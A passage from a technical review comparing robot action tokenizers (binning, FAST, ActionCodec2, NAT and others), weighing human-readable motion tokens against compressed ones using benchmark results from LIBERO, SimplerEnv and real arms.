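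This view began with FAST's results, but later tokenizers have overtaken FAST. *FASTer* (2025) reports a better balance between accuracy and code length. Dong and colleagues measured 95.5% on LIBERO with ActionCodec and 90.6% with FAST, using the same backbone for both. ActionCodec also learned faster, reaching 89.5% after 5,000 training steps, compared with 38.6% for FAST.

Some of this later work suggests that effective compression is not enough by itself. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared 22 learned tokenizers on Robomimic, a simulated benchmark. Each compressed a chunk of actions to eight tokens, with 128 possible values per token. With standard training, two failed completely and the others had success rates from 45% to 85%. Once reconstruction was accurate enough, further differences in accuracy did not explain the ranking.

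Dong and colleagues point out that, besides length, it matters how many tokens stay the same when the chunk shifts slightly in time. They built versions of one tokenizer with different amounts of overlap between neighbouring chunks. After 500 training steps, a policy using the version with 70% overlap succeeded in 33.4% of trials on LIBERO's goal suite, compared with 8.2% for an ordinary learned codebook and 2% for FAST. Short codes can therefore differ greatly in how easily a network learns them.

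### Redundancy and locality

A defender of readable tokens can accept the information argument and still reject the conclusion that tokens must spread over a whole chunk. The argument counts against redundant tokens, which mostly repeat what earlier tokens have already fixed, but not against local tokens, which each cover a small part of the chunk. Binned tokens are always local, but they are very redundant only at high control rates. At five actions per second, by the estimate above, a binned token still adds almost 6 of its possible 8 bits, and OpenVLA learned well from such data.

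More recently, Chen and colleagues trained a binned policy on eight-step chunks, using 56 tokens for each. The robot succeeded in 67.7% of Robomimic trials when it executed four steps before predicting again, and in 68.6% when it executed eight. Both rates were slightly above the average for the learned tokenizers with standard training, but the tokenizers trained with Chen and colleagues' improved method averaged 74.5% and 72.3%.

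The same experiment suggests that the later tokens among those 56 were partly but not wholly redundant. In a second version, the policy predicted only the first eight tokens, which cover the first action and one value of the next, and a lookup in the training data filled in the remaining 48. When the robot executed four steps at a time, this policy succeeded in 51.0% of trials, about three quarters of the full policy's rate. When it executed eight, the policy succeeded in only 28.1%. Chen and colleagues also note that the 179,622 different chunks in the training data had 179,621 different beginnings, so the first eight tokens almost always identify the rest. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than the success rates, because with 256 intervals per value, two recordings will rarely agree on eight values exactly, even if the motion that follows is hard to predict.

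Developers can also discourage copying without changing the tokens. *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) has an unmodified vision-language model write each action value as an ordinary whole number. Its training method masks random characters in the action text, so the model has to use the images and can't just continue a series of numbers. VLA-0 reached 94.7% on LIBERO without pretraining on large robot datasets, and removing the masking lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Copying therefore did little damage even without masking, unlike in the five-action version of OpenVLA. The two experiments used different models, training methods and LIBERO suites, but together they indicate that copying depends on more than the form of the tokens. Neither tested a task at 50 actions per second, where the problem should be worst.

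Another option is to bin fewer moments and interpolate between them. Pertsch and colleagues varied the sampling rate of binning when they compared how accurately tokenizers reconstruct motion, and FAST needed fewer tokens than binning for high accuracy. But they trained no robot policies on the sparser bins, so their experiments show that binning every step fails on fast, dexterous tasks, but not how a less redundant local code would perform. Dong and colleagues have since built such a code in ActionCodec2. Each token sets part of the motion for one step or a few neighbouring steps, and the code outperforms FAST on the same backbone.

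## The case for tokens that people can read

The arguments for compression concern how well a network learns, and a defender of readable tokens can accept most of them. The defender starts instead from what people need to know about a machine that works near them. The strongest version of the argument has four steps:

1. People must be able to inspect robots that can hurt them.
2. An explanation that someone produces after training may misdescribe the policy.
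3. A representation that people can read by construction avoids this risk.
4. Where the stakes are high, some loss of performance is therefore acceptable.

Roboticists rarely make this argument about action tokens. In their work on ActionCodec, Dong and colleagues list four properties of a good tokenizer: overlap between neighbouring chunks, little redundancy in the vocabulary, a close fit between tokens and the images and instructions, and tokens that depend little on each other. They do not mention human readers. The reasoning in steps 2 and 3 comes from the general literature on interpretable models, especially Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had mainly courts, hospitals and lenders in mind. The case for readable tokens extends that work to robots, and some parts transfer better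 than others.

Robotics papers support the demand for inspection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large pretrained models, argues that governing them requires evidence of what a robot perceived, planned, decided and executed. *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (2025) calls for policies in safety-critical work to be interpretable as well as effective, and adds a complexity penalty to the training objective. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) says developers must build safety in from the beginning.

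None of these papers singles out tokens as the part to make readable, and other researchers have chosen different parts. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and Pranger, 2026) turns the shield, a program that restricts a policy to safe actions, into a hierarchy of decision trees. The top tree sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) instead puts variables with a known meaning inside the policy. A developer could therefore accept the first step and still use compressed tokens.

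### Explanations produced after training

Rudin mainly objects to training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and presenting it as an explanation. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

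An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The fitted model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply that this criticism fits methods that look only at inputs and outputs. Other methods use the network's internals, and researchers can test whether the results of these methods are faithful. In one such test of methods that highlight the important parts of an image, Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Crook and colleagues add that even an incomplete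 explanation can expose a fault, such as a classifier's reliance on something irrelevant.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, questions the standard of strict fidelity. Scientists have never demanded it of their models, and physicists learn a good deal from gas laws that ignore the forces between molecules. Sullivan sees the task as separating useful simplification from deception. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that doctors may make more accurate decisions with an AI system when they have an approximate account of how it works.

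These replies show that Rudin's "must" is too strong. An imitation of a whole model has to differ from it somewhere, but a statement about one part of the model can be exactly true. For example, a program can compute the exact cosine shares for FAST after training. Whether a simplified account is good enough depends on who uses it. An engineer looking for common weaknesses can work with one that is usually right, but an accident investigator needs to know what happened in a single case. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) warns that in safety-critical uses an unreliable explanation may be worse than none. The second step of the argument therefore holds as a warning about particular methods, and researchers have to test how reliable those methods are.

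### How much of the policy becomes readable

An interpretable model in Rudin's sense is readable from input to output. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within two years from three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and see the reason for each prediction.

A VLA with binned tokens is far from Rudin's ideal, because people can inspect only the last step, from token to motion. The network that chooses the tokens has billions of parameters, as it would with FAST. The lookup program that Grachev and colleagues ran on LIBERO comes closer, because a person can replay the recorded movements behind each command.

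*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* raises another difficulty in its criticism of standard explanation methods. A robot makes hundreds of interdependent decisions per second, and explaining each in isolation misses the reasoning that connects them. Reading each token in isolation, at 105 tokens per second, misses that reasoning too.

Within that last step, however, binning offers a guarantee that a more natural kind of readable output lacks. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes policies that express actions in phrases such as "close gripper", which match the way people talk about plans. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model, which controlled an arm that pushes blocks around a table, to produce both a sentence about its next step and binned tokens for the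 movement. Although their aim was transparency and their tokens were readable, they relied on the sentence to inform people.

Such a sentence isn't guaranteed to describe the movement correctly. In their tests, the sentences shared about half their words with the reference descriptions. But the cosine similarity between predicted and demonstrated movements, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.04 when the model produced the action first and 0.01 when it produced the sentence first. A plausible sentence could apparently accompany a movement in the wrong direction. This mismatch can't occur between a binned token and the command, because the token is the command.

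### Whether readability has to cost performance

Rudin would not need the fourth step, because *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

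Rudin also uses the Rashomon set argument to explain why accurate interpretable models are likely to exist. The Rashomon set contains all models that predict a dataset about equally well. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

Crook and colleagues answer that Rudin has not shown that these sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that even if a simple model exists, finding it may take too long. They consider the argument least plausible for images and language, where decades of work with hand-made features fell short of what deep networks later achieved. A VLA takes both images and language as input. Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define for images, but cites networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, and are roughly as accurate as ordinary networks.

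Evidence from robots is mixed. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* notes that controllers written as readable programs typically lose the performance that made neural networks attractive. But binned tokens restrict a policy much less than a readable program does. The network behind them can be as complex as any other, and apart from rounding it can express the same motions as one that uses FAST. If it performs worse, the cause is training or decoding speed, which developers may be able to improve. VLA-0 performed well on LIBERO with readable tokens, but binning failed completely on table clearing and shirt folding.

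Crook and colleagues propose considering development time alongside performance and explainability. When that time is fixed, a developer may have to give up some performance for explainability, or the reverse, but more time can improve both. This fits tokenizers well, since most recent effort has gone into compressed ones and less into ones people can read.

Accepting worse performance for readability goes further than Rudin's two policy proposals, neither of which would require a robot maker to accept a lower success rate. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, which is weaker, would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

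Elsewhere, Rudin does specify how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The objective for fitting rule-based models is to minimise the share of errors plus λ times the number of conditions. With λ = 0.01, the method gives up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one condition. A robot developer could also decide how much performance to give up for readable tokens, but the right amount depends on what a failure does. For a robot that hands tools to a person, a lower success rate may itself mean more injuries. Crook and colleagues say the weighting depends on the risks of each use, and suggest that explainability might come first in a court and performance in medicine. High stakes alone therefore don't favour readable tokens. Their defender also has to show that people can prevent more harm by reading them than the weaker policy causes.

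### What readable tokens would add

The most distinctive benefit is a probability for each joint at each moment. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe how OpenVLA computes, for every action dimension d, a probability p_k^(d) for each possible token k. They take the highest probability in each dimension as the policy's confidence in that part of the movement, and average over the D dimensions to get a single score:

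c = (1/D) Σ_d max_k p_k^(d).

When each token encodes one action dimension, researchers can correct the model's confidence for each dimension separately. This may matter because the gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, while large wrist rotations are rare. A FAST token often mixes several dimensions, so its probability can't be assigned to any one of them.

Binned tokens would also provide a log in physical units. If a gripper can move up to 50 mm in either direction per step, token 166 for sideways movement means a movement of about 15 mm. An investigator can work this out years later from the range and the number of intervals. With a learned codebook, the investigator needs the exact decoder network the robot was using that day.

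Finally, a person or a safety program can correct one command without changing the others. Suppose the gripper must not descend more than 5 mm per step near someone's hand. With binning, the program blocks a fixed set of tokens at one position in the sequence, and the policy picks the best of those that remain. The decoder leaves every other command as it was, and the policy can account for the change when it generates later tokens. With FAST, whether a token breaks the limit depends on the other tokens in the chunk. If the commands are displacements, though, a corrected token shifts all later gripper positions unless later tokens compensate.

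### The decoded-trajectory objection

A critic can answer that nobody needs to read tokens, because they add nothing to what the decoded actions show about the robot's next moves. *NAT* (2026), a paper on tokenizers for many kinds of robot, points out that the robot executes the decoded actions, not the tokens. Every tokenizer's output decodes into the same format, a table with one row per time step and one column per dimension. A person can plot this table, store it in millimetres or check it against a speed limit.

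This objection removes most of the benefit of a readable log, because a developer can save the decoded actions instead. It also weakens the case for corrections, since a safety program can cap a decoded value just before it reaches the motors. Compressed tokens even have an advantage for monitoring, because their decoder usually releases the whole chunk at once, so a monitor can check a full second of motion before the arm moves. If a robot with binned tokens starts moving as soon as the first action is ready, the monitor can check only the actions generated so far.

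The defender can reply that the trajectory shows only the motion the policy chose, while the token probabilities also show the alternatives. If a cup stands between the gripper and its target, for example, the policy might give 48% to token 166, which moves the gripper left, and 47% to token 89, which moves it right by the same amount. When the policy picks the more probable token, the decoded trajectory shows a smooth movement to the left, and only the probabilities show that moving right was almost as probable.

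This reply is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than it seems to. A log of only the chosen tokens also omits the alternatives, so the robot has to store the probabilities too. At 105 tokens per second with 256 possible values each, it would store 26,880 probabilities per second, or 525 if it kept only the five most probable values for each token.

The probabilities are also conditional. An autoregressive policy assigns a sequence of tokens c_1, …, c_n the probability

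p(c_1, …, c_n | o) = Π_i p(c_i | c_1, …, c_{i−1}, o),

where o is the observation. Once the policy has chosen to go left, it may be almost certain of every later sideways token, because these continue a movement that has already begun. Someone who checks only the fifth step would find a confident policy. High confidence may also come from copying the previous token. And an even split doesn't have to mean that the policy is unsure how to do the task. Perhaps half the people who recorded demonstrations passed the cup on the left and half on the right, and both ways work.

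A developer can still see some of the alternatives when a policy uses compressed tokens. They can sample 20 full sequences from a FAST policy, decode them all and count how many go left. At 29 tokens each, this takes 580 predictions, although a graphics card can compute many of them in parallel. A flow-matching policy allows the same test with different random noise. Binning provides a detailed set of probabilities from computations that the policy performs anyway. This is a real advantage for a monitor that has to react within milliseconds, but it matters little to an investigator who has a week to run the samples.

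### What a policy does and why

Even a perfect record of the movements a robot chose and rejected doesn't explain why it chose them. Wulff and colleagues distinguish transparency, which mainly concerns what a robot does and how, from explainability, which also covers why. They note that transparency can help a person infer the reason but doesn't supply it. Readable tokens provide transparency. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review, describes a problem of explainability instead, which is that people cannot find out why a model chose an action. This undermines their confidence and makes the model harder to validate.

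If an arm stops above a table, binned tokens show zeros for every direction. The policy may have stopped because it detected a hand, or because it copied the zeros from the previous step. Both cases produce the same tokens, but the arm would stop again for the next hand only in the first case.

The information that separates such cases is inside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examined which vocabulary entries are favoured by the vectors that a VLA's layers add to its internal state. Many vectors still favoured groups of words with related meanings, even though robot training had taught the model to output only action tokens, which the paper calls non-semantic. Action tokens also appeared among the favoured entries in every layer, so the model seems to work on its movements from the start rather than translate a finished plan at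 the end, and a person can't see this process in a binned output.

People can find some of the reasons for a robot's actions without examining the network's internals, but they have to run experiments. Fei and colleagues discovered that OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring its instructions only by changing the words in them. Binned tokens would not have revealed this, because the robot moved as if it were following the instructions.

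## The case that tokens can be both compact and readable

A third view is that only some designs force a trade-off between readable tokens and short sequences, so developers can avoid it. A token can cover several joints or several steps, which keeps sequences short, and still have a fixed meaning that a person can look up. This view has had its strongest support since November 2026, when Dong and colleagues presented ActionCodec2, a tokenizer built this way. NAT, a learned tokenizer, supports it less directly. Its tokens follow the order of the motion, and its developers measured how much that ordering reduces success.

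### Motion primitives with error feedback

ActionCodec2 contains no neural network. It builds motion from primitives, which are fixed small movements such as 10 mm upward, and the decoder adds each primitive to the current position. When the encoder converts a recorded demonstration, it tracks the position the decoder would reach and chooses the next primitive to correct any difference from the recorded position.

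In the earlier example of an arm that moves 3.4 mm three times, rounding each movement separately to a multiple of 10 mm left the arm 10.2 mm behind. With feedback, the encoder rounds the whole error that has built up:

| Step | Error before correction | Primitive chosen | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 mm | 0 mm | 3.4 mm |
| 2 | 6.8 mm | 10 mm | −3.2 mm |
| 3 | 0.2 mm | 0 mm | 0.2 mm |

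The decoded arm moves once and stays within 5 mm of the recorded one.

The same reasoning gives the number of primitives. Let the arm move at most b in either direction along one axis per step, and let the tolerance be ε. Before each correction, the error can lie anywhere from −(b + ε) to b + ε, an interval of length 2b + 2ε. One primitive can correct any error within ε of its own value, so it covers a stretch of length 2ε. The number needed to cover the whole interval is

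N = ⌈(2b + 2ε) / 2ε⌉ = ⌈1 + range / (2 × tolerance)⌉,

where the range is 2b and the brackets mean rounding up. An arm that moves at up to 1.2 m/s under 15 Hz control travels at most 80 mm per step, so its range is 160 mm. With a tolerance of 5 mm, N is 1 + 160/10 = 17. Binning absolute positions across a 4 m workspace at the same tolerance would take 400 intervals. The list also shrinks as the control rate rises, because the arm covers less distance per step. At 30 Hz, the same arm would need only nine primitives.

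Dong and colleagues prove that no decoder reading one symbol per step can guarantee the tolerance with fewer symbols, even if its symbols change meaning with the arm's position. Giving each symbol a fixed meaning therefore doesn't increase the number of symbols needed for the guarantee. But the proof is about guaranteeing the tolerance for every motion the arm could make, so it doesn't show how many tokens typical motion needs or how easily a network learns them. The guarantee also applies only to encoding recorded motion. When a policy runs, there is no recorded path to compare with, and a wrongly predicted token can still send the arm the wrong way.

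### Merging primitives without loss

With seven coordinates at 15 steps per second, the primitives still produce 105 symbols per second, as many as binning. ActionCodec2 shortens the sequence with the Set-BPE algorithm. In FAST, byte-pair encoding can merge only numbers that are adjacent in a fixed order. In Set-BPE, each symbol includes its coordinate, so the order doesn't matter. For example, the algorithm can merge a downward movement with a rotation about the vertical axis.

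Set-BPE first merges symbols that often occur in the same step, then tokens in neighbouring steps, so that one token can represent a steady movement lasting several steps. Each round adds the merge that removes the most tokens from the data, until the vocabulary has 4,096 entries. Every merge is reversible, so merging does not change the decoded motion.

Suppose the vocabulary contains these three tokens:

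| Token | Fixed expansion |
|---|---|
| A | Two steps: 10 mm down, no other movement or rotation, gripper open |
| B | One step: 10 mm forward |
| C | One step: no movement up, down or sideways, no rotation, gripper closed |

If a policy outputs tokens A, B, C, token A fills the first two steps, which the robot can execute immediately. Token B sets the forward movement of the third step, since that is the earliest unfinished one. Token C completes that step, and the decoder releases the step for execution.

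Dong and colleagues fitted a universal version to about 20,000 hours of data from 24 kinds of robot, using a single CPU machine. At 15 Hz it averages 8.8 tokens per second for gripper motion and 10.8 for joint motion. The gripper figure is a twelfth of what binning needs, but it comes from the data used for fitting. The same settings took 12.2 tokens per second on a separate evaluation sample, and a test of Set-BPE on unseen episodes took 29.8 tokens per 20 steps. Tightening the tolerance from 5 mm to 1 mm raises the average from 8.8 to 20.7 tokens per second. The developers concede that chunk tokenizers may compress highly dynamic motion better.

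Dong and colleagues calculate that, for the arm with 17 primitives, a code for the whole chunk can save at most 0.09 of the 4.09 bits per step and axis. This limit again assumes a guarantee for every possible motion. Real demonstrations are far more regular, and Set-BPE's savings come from that regularity.

### Reading an ActionCodec2 token

A person can use a table of 4,096 rows to look up which coordinates a token sets, for how many steps and to what values. The universal versions use metres and radians, so the reader doesn't need the range or percentiles of a particular dataset. On held-out gripper data, 60% of tokens cover one step, 21% cover two, and 15% cover four or more.

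Only a token's starting time depends on earlier tokens. If the policy had output a one-step version of token A, tokens B and C would take effect a fifteenth of a second earlier, but B would still mean forward. In FAST, a similar error can assign numbers to the wrong joint. During decoding, a program blocks any token that doesn't fit the free places, and Dong and colleagues saw no malformed sequence in 12,510 episodes. ActionCodec2 therefore comes very close to inspectable tokenization, but to place a token in time, a person has to track which steps earlier tokens have filled, whereas with binning they only have to count the earlier tokens.

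A single token read alone can still mislead. A slow, steady movement of 3.4 mm per step becomes a pause, a 10 mm movement and another pause, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the arm is meant to stop. A person has to look at several steps to recognise slow motion. Rotations also take some practice to read, because the three rotation values describe a single turn about a slanted axis, not three turns in succession.

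The version with the highest simulation scores is harder to read. Its primitives stand for changes in velocity, which reduces the number of basic symbols for gripper control from 176 to 86. A zero means the arm continues at its current velocity. A person has to add up all the earlier changes to find that velocity, and a wrong token alters every later movement until another token corrects it. So these tokens are not local in time, although a program can decode them with simple addition.

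### Results on the same backbone

To compare tokenizers, Dong and colleagues trained the same VLA, called G0.5, with each of them. Besides LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, they used SimplerEnv, which simulates a small WidowX arm on four tabletop tasks. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Tokenizer | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 92.8 | 69.7 | 86.0 |
| ActionCodec | 95.1 | 69.4 | 64.4 |
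| OAT, at a matched token rate | 96.4 | 73.2 | 19.0 |
| ActionCodec2, universal | 96.7 | 74.8 | 91.9 |
| ActionCodec2, universal, velocity version | 98.2 | 79.5 | 93.8 |

The more readable universal version beats FAST on all three benchmarks, by four to six points. Its lead over OAT on LIBERO is small enough to be due to chance. The velocity version adds between 1.5 and 4.7 points and accounts for most of the gain in robustness to a changed starting pose. It scored 85.3% in that category of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 65.7% for the more readable version and 64.5% for FAST. Greater readability may therefore still reduce performance, even within ActionCodec2.

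The more readable version also did much better than FAST on a real Franka arm. The policies learned from DROID and were tested on sorting sweets by colour, storing snacks, nesting cups and unfolding a towel in scenes they had not seen. Over 50 trials each, the universal ActionCodec2 policy completed 73.9% of the milestones and the FAST policy completed 50.8%. The ActionCodec2 policy took about 50 milliseconds to produce an action after receiving an observation, which fits within one 67-millisecond control step, while the FAST policy took 607 milliseconds.

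ActionCodec2 is fast because it is a streaming tokenizer, which releases the first action while the policy is still generating the rest. Dong and colleagues isolated this effect by running LIBERO against a 20 Hz clock. The simulation no longer paused while the policy computed, and the arm received zero motion whenever no action was ready:

| Tokenizer and release | Success on LIBERO at 20 Hz | Average wait for the first action |
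|---|---|---|
| FAST, whole chunk | 35.9% | 1,348 ms |
| ActionCodec, whole chunk | 84.5% | 574 ms |
| OAT, whole chunk | 87.2% | 661 ms |
| ActionCodec2, whole chunk | 73.1% | 1,023 ms |
| ActionCodec2, streaming | 91.0% | 122 ms |

The two ActionCodec2 rows use the same trained policy, so streaming alone accounts for the 18-point difference. Without streaming, ActionCodec2 would have done worse than OAT and the first ActionCodec, which both use tokens people can't read. Even with streaming, its lead over OAT is under four points, and parallel decoding could change the ranking again.

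A policy with tokens for each step can also react in the middle of a chunk. When Dong and colleagues varied object weight, friction and joint damping, adding the robot's measured state to the policy's input after every action raised success from 64.7% to 79.0%. When the objects moved around the table, the share of successful grasps rose from 27.6% to 46.2%. In the tests with changed physics, they restricted each token to a single step, so the policy benefited from the same locality in time that helps a person read the tokens.

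### The missing control

These results show that a code with a fixed, readable meaning can outperform FAST, but not which part of the design is responsible, because ActionCodec2 differs from FAST in its error feedback, physical units, time order and method of merging. The universal version also produces more small movements than one fitted to a single benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, 42% of its rotation commands were one degree or less, compared with 16% for the version fitted to that benchmark's training data. Dong and colleagues suggest that making more small movements may reduce accumulated errors.

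Merging was the only part of the tokenizer they replaced in a controlled test. With ordinary byte-pair encoding on the same primitives, success on LIBERO fell from 96.9% to 94.3%. They did not train a policy on unmerged primitives or on ordinary binning. Unmerged primitives would be the easiest for a person to read, since each would set one coordinate in one step. If a policy using them failed, merging would be essential. If it also scored close to 97%, error feedback would matter more than compression, and a slow robot might not need merged tokens.

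ActionCodec2 was not tested on shirt folding or cluttered table clearing, the tasks on which binned policies made no progress. It may well handle them, because it resamples motion to 15 Hz and uses far fewer tokens than binning, but unfolding a towel with one arm is a weaker test than folding a shirt with two.

Unreadable codes may also have room to improve. Chen and colleagues changed only the training of learned tokenizers, making tokens easier for a policy to predict and ensuring that unfamiliar combinations would still decode to sensible actions. This raised success by an average of 21.8 percentage points in VLAs and 36.7 on real robots. ActionCodec2's lead over today's compressed tokenizers may therefore shrink as those tokenizers improve, so it is not a fixed measure of how readability affects performance.

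### NAT and the price of time order

NAT uses neural networks but keeps its tokens in time order. Its encoder divides a chunk into groups of consecutive steps and produces one vector for each group. The encoder is causal, meaning that each output depends only on present and past inputs. Its convolutions combine each value only with earlier neighbours, and its recurrent layer processes the motion from beginning to end. Several residual rounds of finite scalar quantization turn the vectors into tokens. The decoder is also causal, so later tokens never change actions it has already produced.

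In the universal version, 14 tokens represent 32 steps. The first four tokens determine the first eight actions, and the next groups of three, four and three tokens each determine eight more. At LIBERO's 20 Hz, one second of motion takes 9 tokens, compared with 24 for the universal version of FAST and 140 for binning.

To measure how much this time order lowers performance, the developers also trained a version whose encoder and decoder could use the whole chunk. *NAT* reports that policies succeeded in 75.8 ± 3.6% of trials on LIBERO's long tasks with the causal version and 77.5 ± 3.1% with the other. The 1.7-point difference is the most direct available estimate of the loss from time order, and it is well within the uncertainty. If the two errors are independent, the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 6.

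The estimate covers only the performance lost by keeping tokens in time order, because both versions use learned tokens that people can't read. The order also isn't strict when a demonstration is encoded, since the coarsest tokens each summarise two groups of steps and can draw on up to four future steps. This doesn't happen when the robot decodes its own predictions.

For the main comparison, the developers trained small VLAs with 450 million parameters on four simulated benchmarks at once. Each VLA acted either through its tokens or through an added flow-matching head:

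| Benchmark | NAT tokens | FAST tokens | NAT training, flow head | FAST training, flow head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 90.8% | 62.0% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Meta-World | 22.8% | 20.9% | 45.7% | 43.9% |
| Robomimic | 81.2% | 29.1% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| RoboCasa | 50.9% | 37.6% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| Mean | 61.4% | 37.4% | 73.6% | 71.4% |

NAT's lead over FAST is large here, but FAST reached 92.8% on LIBERO with the G0.5 backbone, so the gap depends heavily on the model and training. The flow head matched NAT's tokens on LIBERO and did clearly better elsewhere, although it received an extra stage of training. NAT produced its first actions after 19 milliseconds, compared with 42 for its flow head and 98 for FAST.

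On a real arm, NAT succeeded in 55% of 40 trials and FAST in 35%. NAT did better on three of four tasks but placed grapes on a plate in only 2 of 10 trials, compared with 7 for FAST. In the failed trials, the gripper seemed to close above the grapes. The robot executed 16 actions between observations, so it may not have been able to correct the height in time.

NAT's time order helps a person less than ActionCodec2's table does. A NAT token's position shows the earliest action it can affect, but the token may also influence later actions because the decoder uses earlier vectors when it computes each group of actions. The token's effect on each joint depends on the other tokens and on a nonlinear network. After four tokens, a monitor can check the first eight actions because later tokens won't change them, but it has to check the decoded actions rather than the tokens.

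### Order and similarity in other codes

Other tokenizers give their codes some structure without making them readable. OAT, for example, orders its tokens from coarse to fine, and this order matters for learning. When Liu and colleagues removed the training step that creates it, success on LIBERO's long tasks dropped from 56.3% to 35.2%. In one of their examples, the mean squared error of the decoded motion fell from 0.592 with one token to 0.038 with four and 0.009 with eight.

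The word "causal" can obscure the difference between OAT's token order and NAT's. Liu and colleagues call OAT's order causal because each token builds on the ones before it. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the word in a similar sense for a tokenizer that adds detail at successive noise levels. In both cases, the first token can affect the last moment of the chunk. NAT's order also follows physical time, which someone needs in order to check the robot's next action.

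ActionPiece aims to give similar movements similar codes. During training, Lian and colleagues choose a similar and a very different movement for each action chunk, and they penalise the tokenizer if the similar one doesn't get the closer code. To test the result, they rank each chunk's 32 nearest neighbours by physical distance and compare the ranking before and after encoding and decoding, with a perfect match scoring 1. The score rose from 0.902 for an ordinary residual codebook to 0.953, while success rose from 90.9% to 94.8% on LIBERO and from 60.4% to 68.8% on LIBERO-Plus.

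If similar codes produce similar movements, predicting a neighbouring code by mistake should do less harm. *Behavior-Aligned Action Tokenization for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) pursues the same aim by giving similar codes to similar motions from different tasks. But a person still can't look up what movement a code represents.

BEAST comes closer to readable tokens. It represents the motion as a smooth curve and encodes the control points that shape it, in time order. Each control point influences only a nearby part of the curve, according to a fixed formula. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, BEAST scored 95.5% on LIBERO, above FAST, and 86.5% on SimplerEnv, about equal to FAST. This suggests that ActionCodec2 isn't the only way to combine short codes with local, predictable effects.

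### Language models that write motion tokens

Dong and colleagues also let general-purpose AI models control simulated robots by writing ActionCodec2 tokens directly. The models could save useful sequences as macros, with names and descriptions in their own words. One macro moved the closed gripper 10 cm along one axis in 0.67 seconds. Another lowered the open gripper over a block, closed it, and lifted to test the grip.

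In a task that requires finding the right order of three blocks by trial and error, GPT-6 Astra needed about 45 decisions per attempt when it specified absolute gripper positions. With tokens and macros, it needed 17.0 in the first round and 8.3 in the fourth. With the saved macros, Claude Opus 5.5 completed a new rearrangement task in 16 decisions. Without them, it failed after 63. This second comparison had only one trial with macros and one without, so it is an example rather than a measurement.

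The macros show that ActionCodec2 tokens can serve as building blocks for movements that a model can describe in words. They don't show that other tokens couldn't do the same, because the experiments didn't include FAST or a learned codebook for comparison. Writing a movement deliberately is also easier than predicting a policy's mistakes from its tokens.

In a longer experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 searched two cabinets for a measuring cup and tongs and first completed the task on its twentieth attempt. An operator edited the notes it carried from one attempt to the next. Most of the lasting rules in these notes concerned how to interpret camera images and gripper readings rather than how to move. Knowing exactly what each token does would not have prevented the model from mistaking a peeler for the cup and spending forty decisions trying to grasp it.

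People can also use tokens they can't read if a program translates for them. In Chan and Kao's user studies, such a program steered a π0-FAST policy by inserting FAST tokens as the policy closed a drawer and swapped sponges.

Dong and colleagues did not test whether people can read their tokens, and neither did *NAT*. A useful test would give one group ActionCodec2 tokens with the lookup table and another group the decoded trajectories, then compare how quickly and accurately each group recognises a wrong movement.

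## How much success readable tokens cost

The fairest way to measure the loss from readable tokens is to train policies that differ only in their tokenizer. Two teams did this on LIBERO in 2026, and both included binning. The binned policy scored 37 percentage points below FAST in one comparison and 3 points below in the other. The smaller gap is the better guide to what binning can achieve on LIBERO, because the larger one seems to depend on how the team trained its policies.

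### Two results for binning on LIBERO

Dong and colleagues found the large gap when they introduced ActionCodec in February 2026. They started from SmolVLM2, a vision-language model with 2.2 billion parameters and no robot pretraining. They added vocabulary entries for the action tokens and trained the whole network for 30,000 steps on all four suites. Their baselines included a policy that writes action values as text and the learned codebook of MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA.

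| Tokenizer | Steps per chunk | Tokens per chunk | Time per chunk | Actions per second | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 8 | 56 | 2.6 s | 3.1 | 53.4% |
| Binning | 20 | 140 | 4.9 s | 4.1 | 3.5% |
| Numbers as text | 8 | 312 | 12.7 s | 0.6 | 49.6% |
| Numbers as text | 20 | 779 | 33.8 s | 0.6 | 20.4% |
| VQ-VLA | 5 | 4 | 0.7 s | 7.7 | 60.5% |
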